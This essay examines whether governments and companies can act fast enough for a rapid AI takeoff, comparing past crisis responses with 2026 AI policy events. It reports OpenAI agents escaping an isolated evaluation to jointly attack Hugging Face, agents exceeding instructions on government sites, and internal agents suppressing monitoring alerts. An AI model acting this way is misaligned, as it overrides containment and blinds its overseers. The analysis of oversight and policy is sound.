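Lehman filed for bankruptcy on September 15, 2008. The next day the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, agreed to lend $85 billion to the insurer AIG. A law from the 1930s let its governors make emergency loans in "unusual and exigent circumstances" without asking Congress. The Treasury needed Congress to approve the much larger sum it wanted, and on September 20 it sent over a three-page proposal. The House rejected the resulting bill on September 29, and the S&P 500 share index fell by almost 9 percent that day. Four days later the House passed an amended version and the president signed it.

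Treasury officials had a head start. In April, after the near-collapse of another investment bank, Bear Stearns, they had written a plan called "Break the Glass" with options for rescuing the banking system.

The Treasury had asked for the money to buy bad mortgage assets, but by mid-October it had decided to buy shares in the banks instead, which the law was broad enough to allow. The banking system survived, and because the banks repaid most of the money, the program's final cost was about $31 billion. But the mortgage market had been in obvious trouble since the summer of 2007, and the rescue came more than a year later, too late to prevent a deep recession. New rules for banks took much longer. Congress passed them 22 months after Lehman failed, and agencies didn't finish one of the best-known, a limit on banks' trading for their own profit, until December 2013.

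Congress was even faster in the pandemic. President Trump declared a national emergency over COVID-19 on March 13, 2020, and two weeks later signed the CARES Act, which provided about $2.2 trillion for households, companies and hospitals. The spending required approval from Congress, where almost nobody objected, and the Senate passed the bill 96 to 0. The tax agency already had many people's account details, so the first payments reached bank accounts around April 11.

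The law also relied on the states' unemployment offices, which were poorly prepared. Many had computers too old to calculate a different supplement for each worker, so Congress added a flat $600 a week to everyone's benefits. About two-thirds of eligible workers could then receive more in benefits than they had earned in wages. Federal auditors later estimated fraud in the pandemic unemployment programs at $100 billion to $135 billion. The law still achieved its main purpose, since poverty, measured after government benefits, fell in 2020 even though the economy shrank. Large mistakes were tolerable because overpaying people did far less harm than leaving them without an income.

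### A treaty and two AI bans

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 is the best example of rivals acting quickly. American, British and Soviet negotiators began their final talks in Moscow on July 15 and agreed on a text on July 25. The treaty took effect on October 10, 87 days after the talks began. Kennedy, Macmillan and Khrushchev could settle the text among themselves, although Kennedy then needed the approval of the Senate, which voted 80 to 19 in favor.

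Preparation for the Moscow talks had taken years. Fallout from an American test had sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat in 1954, and the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had been negotiating since 1958. They were stuck on how many inspections the Soviets would accept to check for secret underground tests. In August 1962 the United States and Britain proposed a draft that left out underground tests, and the Moscow talks succeeded on that basis.

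All three governments kept to the ban, but they had agreed on it quickly by leaving out underground tests, the hardest issue. The United States and the Soviet Union each carried out more nuclear tests after the treaty than before it, and nearly all of the later tests were underground. France and China didn't join, and they tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively. A similarly quick agreement on AI might limit public releases, which everyone can see, and leave secret training unrestricted.

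On March 20, 2023, a fault in ChatGPT exposed some users' chat titles and payment details. Ten days later, the president of Italy's data protection authority used an urgent procedure, which doesn't require the other members to vote first, to order OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. It then told users more about how it used their data, let them object to its use in training, asked them to confirm their age, and restored the service on April 28.

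The authority could act quickly because the EU had already spent more than six years bringing its data protection law from proposal to application. The order achieved what the authority wanted, but it changed OpenAI's notices and settings rather than the model's capabilities. The full investigation took until late 2024 and ended in a €15 million fine, which OpenAI challenged in court.

The US government went further on June 12, 2026, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to an essay in the Harvard Law Review. The department issued the order by letter, using a provision of existing export rules that lets it impose a license requirement on a company just by informing it. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that Anthropic shut off both models for every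 customer worldwide to be sure of complying.

Commerce lifted the restrictions 18 days later, after a review of its national security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). The order might not have survived a court challenge, since it is unsettled whether a company "exports" anything when its model answers a foreigner's question. Even so, the order is the clearest evidence that a government can halt an AI product almost at once. Like the Italian order, it applied to one company and didn't stop that company from training new models.

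### What COVID-19 implies for takeoff

The same governments that found trillions of dollars in two weeks did badly at controlling the virus. Experts had warned about pandemics for decades, and in October 2019 an international index ranked the United States and the United Kingdom first and second for preparedness. Early the next year, American health officials sent laboratories test kits that didn't work properly. Other laboratories could have used their own tests, but the declaration of a public health emergency slowed the response by requiring them to get FDA authorization first. The FDA relaxed this requirement on February 29, more than five weeks after the first confirmed American case.

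Britain went into lockdown on March 23, 2020. A public inquiry concluded in 2025 that locking down a week earlier might have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England during the first wave of Covid-19. Cases had been doubling roughly every three days, and at that rate a three-week delay allows seven doublings, or a 128-fold increase.

In 2020, people interested in AI safety argued on an internet forum about what the response to COVID-19 implied for a slow AI takeoff. One participant thought institutions had failed en masse against a simple, well-understood threat. Hospitals didn't start reusing protective equipment even though they would clearly have to within a month, and governments waited about three weeks to lock down when basic arithmetic was enough to see that they should act at once. The same participant thought AI regulators might fail similarly, by using the one tool they knew in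 order to justify their jobs. Technology companies might fail through internal politics, or the military might take over a project. Several companies would probably have similar technology two years before the critical period, and only some would be as careful as New Zealand and Singapore had been with the virus.

The optimist in the exchange accepted that there had probably been mass failure, and that these examples weakened part of the case for optimism. But the optimist didn't expect the same result in a slow takeoff, because institutions could try terrible policies, notice the problems and fix them. The optimist also thought that the people working on AI governance didn't seem to match the caricature of a regulator, and that it would be surprising if small groups working full-time on a problem were wildly irrational by their own standards. The optimist put the chance of human extinction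 in a slow takeoff below 80 percent, and probably below 50 percent, because people could agree not to build powerful AI if making it safe proved impossible.

That optimism is modest, since someone who expected a 45 percent chance of extinction could share it. It also depends on having time to notice mistakes. The pandemic offers some support for it, because the FDA authorized a vaccine 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome. But the optimistic side of the debate thought the pandemic was more like a fast takeoff than a slow one. If so, both sides had reason to expect institutions to do badly in a fast takeoff, and they disagreed mainly about what would happen if there were years to adjust.

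### The Hugging Face break-in

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 tested how institutions respond to an emergency caused by AI. On July 8, OpenAI began experiments to measure its models' hacking skills. By July 11, AI agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated were attacking Hugging Face together. Roughly 1,200 agents had found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

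Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, and OpenAI identified its own models as responsible on July 21. The direct damage was limited. The agents reached some internal datasets and several service credentials, but Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered its public models, according to Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026).

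OpenAI responded first. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it immediately paused research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then restarted them one by one under stricter controls. For two weeks, it also stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards good results, on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold on August 18. According to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026), Sam Altman wrote that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI would act alone until then.

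On August 7, OpenAI separately slowed work on a model called Astra because of its hacking abilities. The company's own safety framework required this, and OpenAI informed the government voluntarily, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). "Voluntarily" may understate the legal pressure, because a large developer that ignores its own published framework could face a penalty under California's SB 53.

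OpenAI paused the training of its latest models again in late September, just after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal government websites (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). The company said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. It still released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

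The outside investigation was quick too. Two METR employees and a researcher from another safety organization, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI between late July and mid-August. METR published their findings on August 26, 44 days after the end of the period they examined, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) appeared the same day. But METR was there at OpenAI's invitation. OpenAI set the scope, which excluded a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and could remove non-public information. METR thought that nothing important to its conclusions was missing, apart from redactions it noted in the text, but it admitted that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators had influenced how it drafted the report. Some critics would prefer a law giving neutral investigators the kind of access that air-crash investigators have.

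Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, a week after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. They were this quick partly because they had started before they knew about the break-in. Their draft is dated July 13, three days before the disclosure. The bill would require developers to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems, and would let the secretary of homeland security order them to do so, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). It would apply to companies with at least $500 million a year in AI revenue and, in general, to models that took at least $100 million worth of computing power to develop. Penalties could reach $20 million a day, according to a news report republished by Lieu's office. On August 6 Lieu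 said Congress had to pass the bill this year, but it had not done so by early December.

The White House chose a voluntary agreement. On September 29, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The companies promised stronger internal controls, an independent outside auditor and a board committee to review the auditors' reports. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee it. The text left open whether the promises would later become law. On October 4, Trump announced a federal task force called the "Super Intelligence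 Force", led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton (*Washington Examiner*).

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, began investigating OpenAI after the attack and sued the company on November 16. In the lawsuit, he calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). Bonta argues that OpenAI misled the public about safety and that its practices are a public nuisance, a legal claim usually aimed at conduct that endangers a whole community. He wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from those practices (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem every major AI lab had identified.

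The table lists these responses by whether anyone outside the company could enforce them.

| Date in 2026 | Response | Could anyone outside the company enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI pauses some research runs | No, OpenAI could restart them when it chose |
| July 23 | Lieu and Moran introduce the AI Kill Switch Act | Not unless Congress passes it |
| August 7 | OpenAI slows work on Astra | Perhaps, through SB 53 |
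| August 18 | OpenAI announces a two-week training pause and a longer hold on its largest run | No |
| August 26 | METR publishes its investigation | No, it only provides information |
| Late September | OpenAI pauses training again | No |
| September 29 | Companies sign the White House accord | No, it is voluntary |
| October 4 | Trump announces a task force | No, the announcement put no duty on developers |
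| November 16 | California sues OpenAI | Only if a judge grants an order |

OpenAI's pauses changed what the company did and set its research back somewhat, although nobody could have forced it to continue them. The government responses did less. California's suit could eventually bind OpenAI, but Bonta filed it 118 days after OpenAI's disclosure and a judge still has to rule. The June order against Anthropic had just shown that Washington had some legal power over AI companies, so a lack of power doesn't explain why it acted slowly. Condon quotes Trump explaining in September that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes" while it led China.

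### Would a fast takeoff allow the same speed?

When governments decided fast, officials usually already had legal authority or a lawmaking body that largely agreed with them. The harm was visible, and only a few people had to agree. In the two financial rescues, the government could also address the immediate problem with money. A fast takeoff would probably meet only some of these conditions.

Some of the necessary legal authority already exists. The Commerce Department could restrict access to a model within a day, but the greater danger in a fast takeoff may come from models that companies use only internally for their own research. Cutting off customers alone would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack. Governments could prepare stronger emergency powers in advance, but the Kill Switch Act would first have to become law.

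A small number of people could probably make the main decisions, since a few companies lead the field. Six of them signed the White House accord on a single day. Rival governments are harder to bring together, but in the same week as OpenAI's second pause, Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed to share information about AI dangers. That is far from an agreement to stop training, and the test-ban negotiators had nearly five years of earlier talks to build on. Having few decision-makers also leaves fewer people to catch a mistake or resist an abuse of power.

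It is less certain that an AI emergency would cause visible harm. The public could see share prices fall in 2008 and hospitals fill up in 2020. It learned of the July attack because the agents had broken into another company, which reported it. If the same agents had stayed inside OpenAI's systems, outsiders might have learned of the attack much later or not at all. A company may also miss problems in its own systems. According to Boone's description of Bonta's lawsuit, OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. A fast takeoff might cause no visible harm until it was too late to respond.

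Even a clear warning might not leave enough time. In the earlier model, a danger with three years' warning at the reference pace leaves only about 110 days if AI progress becomes ten times as fast. The 44 days before METR published its findings would use up 40 percent of that time, and California's lawsuit would come after all of it had passed.

Money would help least in an AI emergency. A government can save a bank by buying its shares, and it can get the money back later if it pays too much. It could also compensate AI companies for a pause, which might make them more willing to accept one. But it can't use money to regain control of a system that has escaped its developers, or to take power back from a group that has seized it permanently.

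## Is slowness the real obstacle?

Even if AI is improving faster than institutions can make decisions, slowness may not be the main problem. Some researchers expect AI to change society over decades, which would leave legislatures plenty of time. Some legal scholars think courts already have most of the law they need, and some critics of AI bills would rather have a late law than a bad one. Others think governments would do little about AI no matter how much time they had.

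### Slow effects

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case that AI's effects will arrive slowly. They also count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so the term doesn't mean unimportant. They treat the invention of AI methods, product development and adoption as separate stages, each with its own speed limits. They therefore expect the large economic and social effects to take decades, and they reject the idea of a fast takeoff.

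Much of Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence comes from work in which mistakes can do serious harm. They had earlier listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime. Most of these still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. One tool for detecting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because safety limited how quickly companies could expand road tests. If AI takes 20 years to change an industry, a law that takes two and a half years will be in time for most of the change.

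Narayanan and Kapoor later wrote in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that the benefits and risks of AI appear when people deploy it, not when companies develop it. They argue that governments therefore have many chances to intervene and needn't worry as much about how fast capabilities grow. They think this would remain true even if AI systems began to improve themselves, because better technical design can't remove obstacles outside the system.

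By November 2026 they were giving more weight to rapid technical progress. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. Their new research organization, STABL, will measure progress toward AI that automates AI research. They still expect human and organizational change to determine how quickly AI has effects. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers firmly rejected the results. But they think slow institutions can do harm. If clinical trials delay new drugs, for example, they want to know how regulators could speed up testing.

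The fullest reply to the original essay is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* by the AI Futures Project, which at the time expected AI to enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years. The group argues that the most aggressive adopters set the pace of adoption. A hospital needs meetings, contracts and training before it can install a sepsis predictor, but a doctor can simply open ChatGPT. The group cites one study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19 to 79 percent in a year.

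These figures show that individuals adopt AI quickly, but not that hospitals or law firms have reorganized their work around it. The group's argument doesn't require such reorganization, because its forecast depends mainly on AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies know how to use the technology and face few rules about using it internally. Narayanan and Kapoor left military AI out of their analysis, so they haven't answered that part of the argument.

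Cotra and Narayanan got closer to the source of the disagreement in their 2025 dialogue, *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* Cotra pointed out that AI won't replace the last human worker until the most cautious adopters allow it, but the first disaster may come from the least cautious, including criminals who ignore regulation. She worried most that companies would use AI almost entirely to build better AI, so outsiders would see little change until it came suddenly. Narayanan replied that the effects on the rest of the world would be gradual whatever happened inside the companies.

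Cotra then asked whether Narayanan would change his mind if outsiders could see inside AI companies and found that AI systems were rapidly gaining authority in many areas, leading teams, making purchasing decisions and moving large sums of money. Narayanan agreed that this would substantially change his views on much of what they had discussed. METR's assessment of Anthropic gave outsiders some of that access, and Anthropic's figure of 26 percent of research and development led by Claude is some evidence of such a shift. But the figure covers only research, not the wider range of authority Cotra described.

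AI systems seem able to cause harm from inside a laboratory without being widely adopted. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, and the attack didn't depend on any customer using them. Narayanan and Kapoor could call the evaluation a form of deployment, since the agents were acting on real computers. But then deployment would follow development almost immediately, and the company might be the only institution able to intervene in time.

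*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) accepts part of this point, acknowledging that attackers can do harm without going through the slow process of organizational adoption. The argument about misuse now rests on resilience, meaning society's capacity to withstand harm and recover. For example, governments could help hospitals, schools and power companies find flaws in their software, and improve the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. The paper argues that restricting access to dangerous capabilities would gain a few months at most, because freely downloadable models are close behind the best closed ones. As a precedent, it cites tools that find security flaws, which have outperformed people for years and were available to anyone, yet became mainly useful to defenders.

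Resilience doesn't avoid the problem of slow institutions, however. Governments would have to pass laws, provide money and get several agencies to cooperate, and Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government is not known for doing these things well. If attackers can use a new model within days, a two-year program to protect hospitals may leave them exposed for most of that time.

Cotra thinks such policy disputes mostly come down to how fast people expect takeoff to be. In Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, she observes that even many of the unworried now expect human-level AI within a decade, but they disagree with the worried about how quickly it would change the physical world. To compare their views, she supposes that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics, and asks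 how many years of progress at the old human pace each calendar year would then bring.

Someone who expected one or two years' worth of technological progress per year might see little reason to slow AI down. Someone who expected a hundred might highly value an extra year or two to adjust to the technology of 2100 before that of 2200 arrived. Unlike a benchmark score, this measure reflects the obstacles that Narayanan and Kapoor emphasize, because slow experiments and factories would keep the number low. But it would give a late warning, because in the fast takeoff that Cotra describes, AI becomes vastly superhuman before physical technology improves much. A government that waited to see faster progress in batteries before acting would have missed most of the takeoff.

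### Laws already on the books

Dickinson argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that existing law already covers most of what AI can do. If so, legislatures have less to keep up with. Dickinson finds that people tend to marvel at a new technology, then fear it, then pass laws against it, from the printing press to ChatGPT. Big companies often shape these laws to suit themselves. General rules about fraud, negligence, contracts and crime can outlast any particular technology, and judges can adapt them as cases arise.

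*How Not to Embarrass the Future* (Dickinson and Frazier, 2025) applies this to AI. In a defamation case, a court decides whether someone is to blame for publishing a false statement that damages a person's reputation. It doesn't matter whether a human wrote the words, so courts can extend the law to chatbots. After an accident with an autonomous machine, a court can ask whether the design was defective, whether the warnings were adequate and whether an operator was careless. Lawsuits also reveal facts about failures that legislators couldn't have predicted.

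Laws with specific requirements can become outdated and still be hard to repeal. Dickinson and Frazier criticize bills that identify dangerous models by the computing power used in training, because many more models will exceed the threshold than legislators intended. They also describe a California rule on the flammability of furniture fabric that became a national standard in practice and spread potentially toxic flame retardants across the country.

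Recent events give this objection some support. The US Commerce Department used existing export rules to restrict Anthropic's models in June 2026, and Italy's regulator used a general data protection law against ChatGPT. Neither had to wait for a law on AI. But both used regulatory powers, while Dickinson prefers rules that judges develop case by case.

Lawsuits are hard to rely on because they mostly come after the harm. Someone has to be hurt, work out the cause and sue, and a federal civil case takes nearly three years to reach trial. *Big AI to humanity* (Butterick, 2026) counted 142 American lawsuits over the use of copyrighted work to train AI; Butterick is a lawyer for the plaintiffs in eight of them. Yet in early December the judge in the *New York Times* case still hadn't decided whether such training was fair use.

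Liability can also prevent harm, because a company that expects to pay for an accident has a reason to avoid it. This works less well if the damage would exceed what the company can pay. If an accident would cause $5 trillion of damage and the company responsible is worth $1 trillion, its shareholders can lose only a fifth of the total, so they have too little reason to spend money on preventing the accident. Liability also can't deter a company from causing human extinction, because nobody would survive to sue it.

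Dickinson and Frazier concede that courts are sometimes slow but think slowness can be a virtue when the alternative is locking in mistakes. For truly new and systemic risks, they would accept narrow, temporary laws. Their case is therefore strongest for harms that courts can compensate, such as defamation and traffic accidents, and weakest for the permanent harms that make a fast takeoff worrying.

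### The value of waiting

Legislators who do want a new law may still be better off passing it later. Rinehart (2025), in *The Value of Waiting*, explains why using the financial concept of a real option, the right but not the obligation to make an investment. For example, a company that owns an oil field can wait to see whether prices rise before it drills. It earns nothing from the field while it waits, but it avoids paying for a well that would lose money. Regulators can likewise wait to use their power until they know more.

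A numerical example shows when this works. Suppose a legislature thinks a proposed AI rule has an even chance of being right. The right rule is worth 100 units. A wrong one costs 60, because companies spend money on pointless work and the rule is hard to repeal. The expected value of acting now is:

0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 60 = 20

If the legislature waits a year, it finds out whether the rule is right and passes it only if it is. The delay reduces the value of the right rule to 80, but the legislature avoids the wrong one:

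0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 0 = 40

Waiting is worth 20 units more than acting now. This result depends on the assumptions, though, as the table shows.

| Assumptions | Act now | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 20 | 40 |
| The legislature learns nothing during the year but passes the rule anyway | 20 | 10 |
| A wrong rule costs only 10, because it soon expires | 45 | 40 |
| The right rule would prevent a catastrophe and is worth 1,000 now or 980 in a year, with a 10 percent chance that a year is too long to wait | 470 | 441 |

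Waiting has value only if the legislature learns something, so a government that plans to wait should pay for research in the meantime. The third row shows the effect of a sunset clause, which makes a law expire unless the legislature renews it. Dickinson and Frazier recommend such clauses to legislators who insist on acting early. In the example, a temporary rule is better than waiting even if there is no catastrophe to prevent.

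When the harm is permanent, a small chance of being too late can outweigh the value of what is learned by waiting. With the numbers in the last row, waiting is worse than acting now if the chance that a year is too long exceeds about 4 percent, compared with 50 percent in the original example. An option is also worth nothing once it expires, and lawmaking uses up much of the time before then. In the earlier response-window model, the institution had six months to spare at the reference pace, so a year's wait would have made it late even without acceleration.

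Rinehart replies that people who say governments can't wait overlook the powers governments already have. The federal government has more than 500 regulations, standards and other documents relevant to AI, as well as powers over consumer protection and product recalls. He thinks detection matters more than prevention for existential risks. But detection helps only if someone can still act on it, and a regulator can't recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded the way it can recall a faulty car.

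The AI Futures Project compares waiting for certainty about AI with the early debate over COVID-19. On March 3, 2020, the economist Tyler Cowen described two camps. "Growthers" looked at the exponential rise in cases and expected a global disaster. "Base-raters" thought the worst outcomes unlikely because the world rarely changes so quickly. Base-raters are often right, but their reasoning failed in 2020. The project accepts that some other scares proved unfounded, and asks only that governments act on their best estimate and don't treat uncertainty as evidence of safety.

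Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can usefully estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe. They argue that forecasts can differ by orders of magnitude because there is no set of similar past events to learn from and no precise model. A legislature can't use the 4 percent threshold if it can't tell a 1 percent chance from a 10 percent chance.

A bad rule might also do permanent harm. Kapoor and Narayanan worry that strict limits on AI models could turn into a lasting expansion of government power over what people may build and publish. If a wrong rule in the catastrophe example did 1,000 units of harm instead of 60, acting now would be worth nothing on average, and waiting would be better unless it was almost certain to be too late. The risk of irreversible harm therefore supports acting early only if governments can undo the rules they make.

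### Unwillingness

More time would do little good if governments didn't want to act. Chatham House, the British think tank, describes binding agreement on many aspects of AI as "close to impossible" at present, because the main parties have incompatible interests. Private companies control the most powerful models and much of the computing power behind them. The United States and China each see AI as a route to dominance, and neither can trust the other to respect limits on military uses. Countries such as the United Kingdom are counting on AI for economic growth and don't want regulation to get in the way. Better-designed summits would not remove these conflicts.

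In a similar American example, Trahan and Obernolte drafted their bill on a single day in April 2026, but it was still waiting for a House vote in early December. Congress hasn't acted on less divisive ideas either. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Asterisk, 2025) sets out views that Narayanan and Kapoor share with the AI Futures Project, whose *AI 2027* describes a fast takeoff. The AI Futures Project says both groups favor transparency requirements, whistleblower protection and incident reporting. Yet Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in 2026 that they had still seen no concrete federal action even where the two groups agreed, so disagreement about takeoff speed can't be the whole explanation.

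We can distinguish slowness from unwillingness by checking whether leaders use the shortcuts they already have. House leaders can bring a bill to a vote within days under a procedure that limits debate and requires a two-thirds majority. If they did so and an agency then spent two and a half years writing the detailed rules, slowness would be the main obstacle. But eleven AI bills came out of committee over the summer, and none had reached the House floor by mid-September. This looks much more like unwillingness, though leaders also have limited floor time and may hold back bills that lack the votes.

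The EU is a better example of slowness. The Commission, the Parliament and the Council all wanted an AI law and still took 39 months to put one into force.

Governments can take much longer to become ready to agree than to complete an agreement once they are. Negotiating and ratifying the Montreal Protocol took only 25 months of the roughly 14 years after the first warning about the ozone layer. The last stage of the 1963 test ban took 87 days, after nearly five years of talks. Not all of the earlier delay came from unwillingness, because scientists needed time to gather evidence and diplomats needed time to find a compromise.

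Slow institutions can make politicians less willing to act. A legislator gets little credit for a law that takes effect after the next election, and may doubt that it will still fit the technology by then. Companies that expect no common rule for three years have less reason to hold back while their competitors continue. Meanwhile, more investors, workers and customers come to depend on AI and may oppose restrictions.

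Unwillingness also slows institutions. Politicians who don't want a rule have little reason to fund an agency that could write one quickly, and they can use every extra step in the process to block the rule. Kapoor and Narayanan blame decades of accumulated veto points and procedures for weakening the US government's ability to act. They think this makes presidential orders tempting, because the president can issue them alone. Such orders save time by bypassing the process that would subject them to democratic control.

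Chatham House thinks a crisis could break the deadlock, because it shortens the time leaders take to decide and weakens those who would block an agreement. After the 2008 financial crisis, governments accepted the stronger bank capital requirements that experts had long considered necessary. But Chatham House warns that crises don't reliably produce good rules, and that the result depends heavily on work done beforehand.

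If governments are unwilling to act until an AI crisis occurs, they will have to negotiate, hire experts and set up inspections in whatever time remains. That could be several years in a slow takeoff but only a few weeks in a fast one, which might be too little time even for governments that by then wanted to act.

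## Can decisions be made in advance, or AI slowed to match?

Governments too slow for AI could settle some questions before a danger arrives, use AI to do their own work faster, or make developers wait. Deciding in advance could save the most time, because the slow work of drafting and voting is done before the emergency, but it only works if someone can tell when the condition for acting has been met. Forecasters who have modeled the main proposals to slow AI down estimate that these would gain weeks or months.

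### Thresholds

A pre-set threshold is a measurable condition, fixed in advance, that triggers a stated action. In a simple example, American stock exchanges normally stop trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 percent below the previous day's close, as they did on four days in March 2020. Everyone can see the index, the halt is automatic, and an unnecessary halt does little harm.

American bank regulators are bound more tightly by decisions made in advance. In the 1980s they let many failing savings banks stay open in the hope that they would recover, which made the eventual losses larger. Congress responded in 1991 by requiring regulators to step in as a bank's capital, the cushion that absorbs its losses, falls through a series of levels. At the lowest level, they generally have 90 days to close the bank or justify doing something else. The law dealt with officials' hesitation,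 but GAO found in 2011 that the triggers had not prevented large losses to the deposit insurance fund during the financial crisis, because a bank's capital tends to fall only after its loans have gone bad.

AI companies write thresholds into their safety frameworks. Typically, a company names a capability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and commits to stronger safeguards once a model has it. OpenAI slowed its work on Astra in August 2026 under such a rule. California's SB 53 gives these frameworks some legal force, but each company chooses its own thresholds and can change them if it publishes the revised framework and its reasons within 30 days.

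The EU's computing threshold is set in law, and a developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching it or learning that a model will reach it. Computing operations are fairly easy to count. The companies' thresholds are more closely tied to the dangers, but people can disagree about whether a model has crossed them.

### Anthropic's early-warning threshold

Anthropic and METR disagreed in this way in 2026 over Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic reaches the threshold when AI doubles the pace of progress, or when the company expects AI to do so.

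METR had already criticized how Anthropic measured this danger. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and agreed that the risk was very low, but found the report's evidence inadequate to establish that. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also pointed out that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it, and recommended indicators that would give earlier warning. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated research among its changes. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the new definitions are more detailed than the statements they replaced.

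In that August report, Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but wrote that a true figure above two was plausible. Using numbers from the private version, METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

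On November 5, METR published its conclusion that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed low catastrophic risk but had plausibly crossed the threshold. Five days later, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build, rather than on observations of current models. In the safety document for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before the investor statement, Anthropic said it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Both statements can be true, since the safety document concerns a single model and the investor statement concerns the company's whole research program.

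If METR's suspicion is right, Anthropic took 118 days to acknowledge the crossing. At 1.9 times the reference pace, that is more than seven months of progress. The delay probably did little direct harm, because the catastrophic risk in July was low by METR's account. But an early warning is supposed to come before the risk is high, and it is less useful if it arrives four months late.

Part of the difficulty is statistical. METR's later estimate for Anthropic was 1.9, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. Under a rule that looks only at the central figure, the company is below the line. But if one reads the range as a rough probability distribution, there is about a 40 percent chance that the true figure is above 2. A better rule would say in advance how sure anyone has to be:

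act if the chance of a crossing exceeds F / (F + M)

Here F is how bad a false alarm would be, and M is how bad it would be to miss a real crossing. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the company should act once the chance of a crossing reaches 10 percent, and 1.9 is easily close enough. If the two are equally bad, it should wait until a crossing is more likely than not. Somebody still has to judge F and M, but they can do it before they know which answer would suit them.

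Anthropic also made nearly every decision. It wrote the threshold, reworded it, measured its own progress and decided when it had crossed. METR saw far more than most outsiders do, but Anthropic's redactions meant the public had to choose between two conclusions it couldn't check. Investors can sue over a misleading prospectus, but people who might be harmed by a model have no similar claim if a developer rounds 1.97 down in a risk report.

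The threshold was still useful. It gave METR a definite question to answer, and the company eventually changed its August answer. A law could go further by letting an independent evaluator or a regulator decide whether the threshold has been met, and by stating what the company must do next.

### Deadlines and defaults

A threshold doesn't help if an agency receives the warning and then takes two years to respond. Legislators can set a deadline, but agencies often miss deadlines when there is no consequence for doing so. A stronger method is to write into the law a default that takes effect if the agency is late.

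Congress made this kind of advance decision in 1984, when it banned companies from burying various kinds of untreated hazardous waste, in stages, unless the Environmental Protection Agency set treatment standards by certain dates. Missing a deadline would have left companies with nowhere to put their waste, so even the industry wanted the standards on time. The agency issued the last major set on the day of the final deadline in May 1990.

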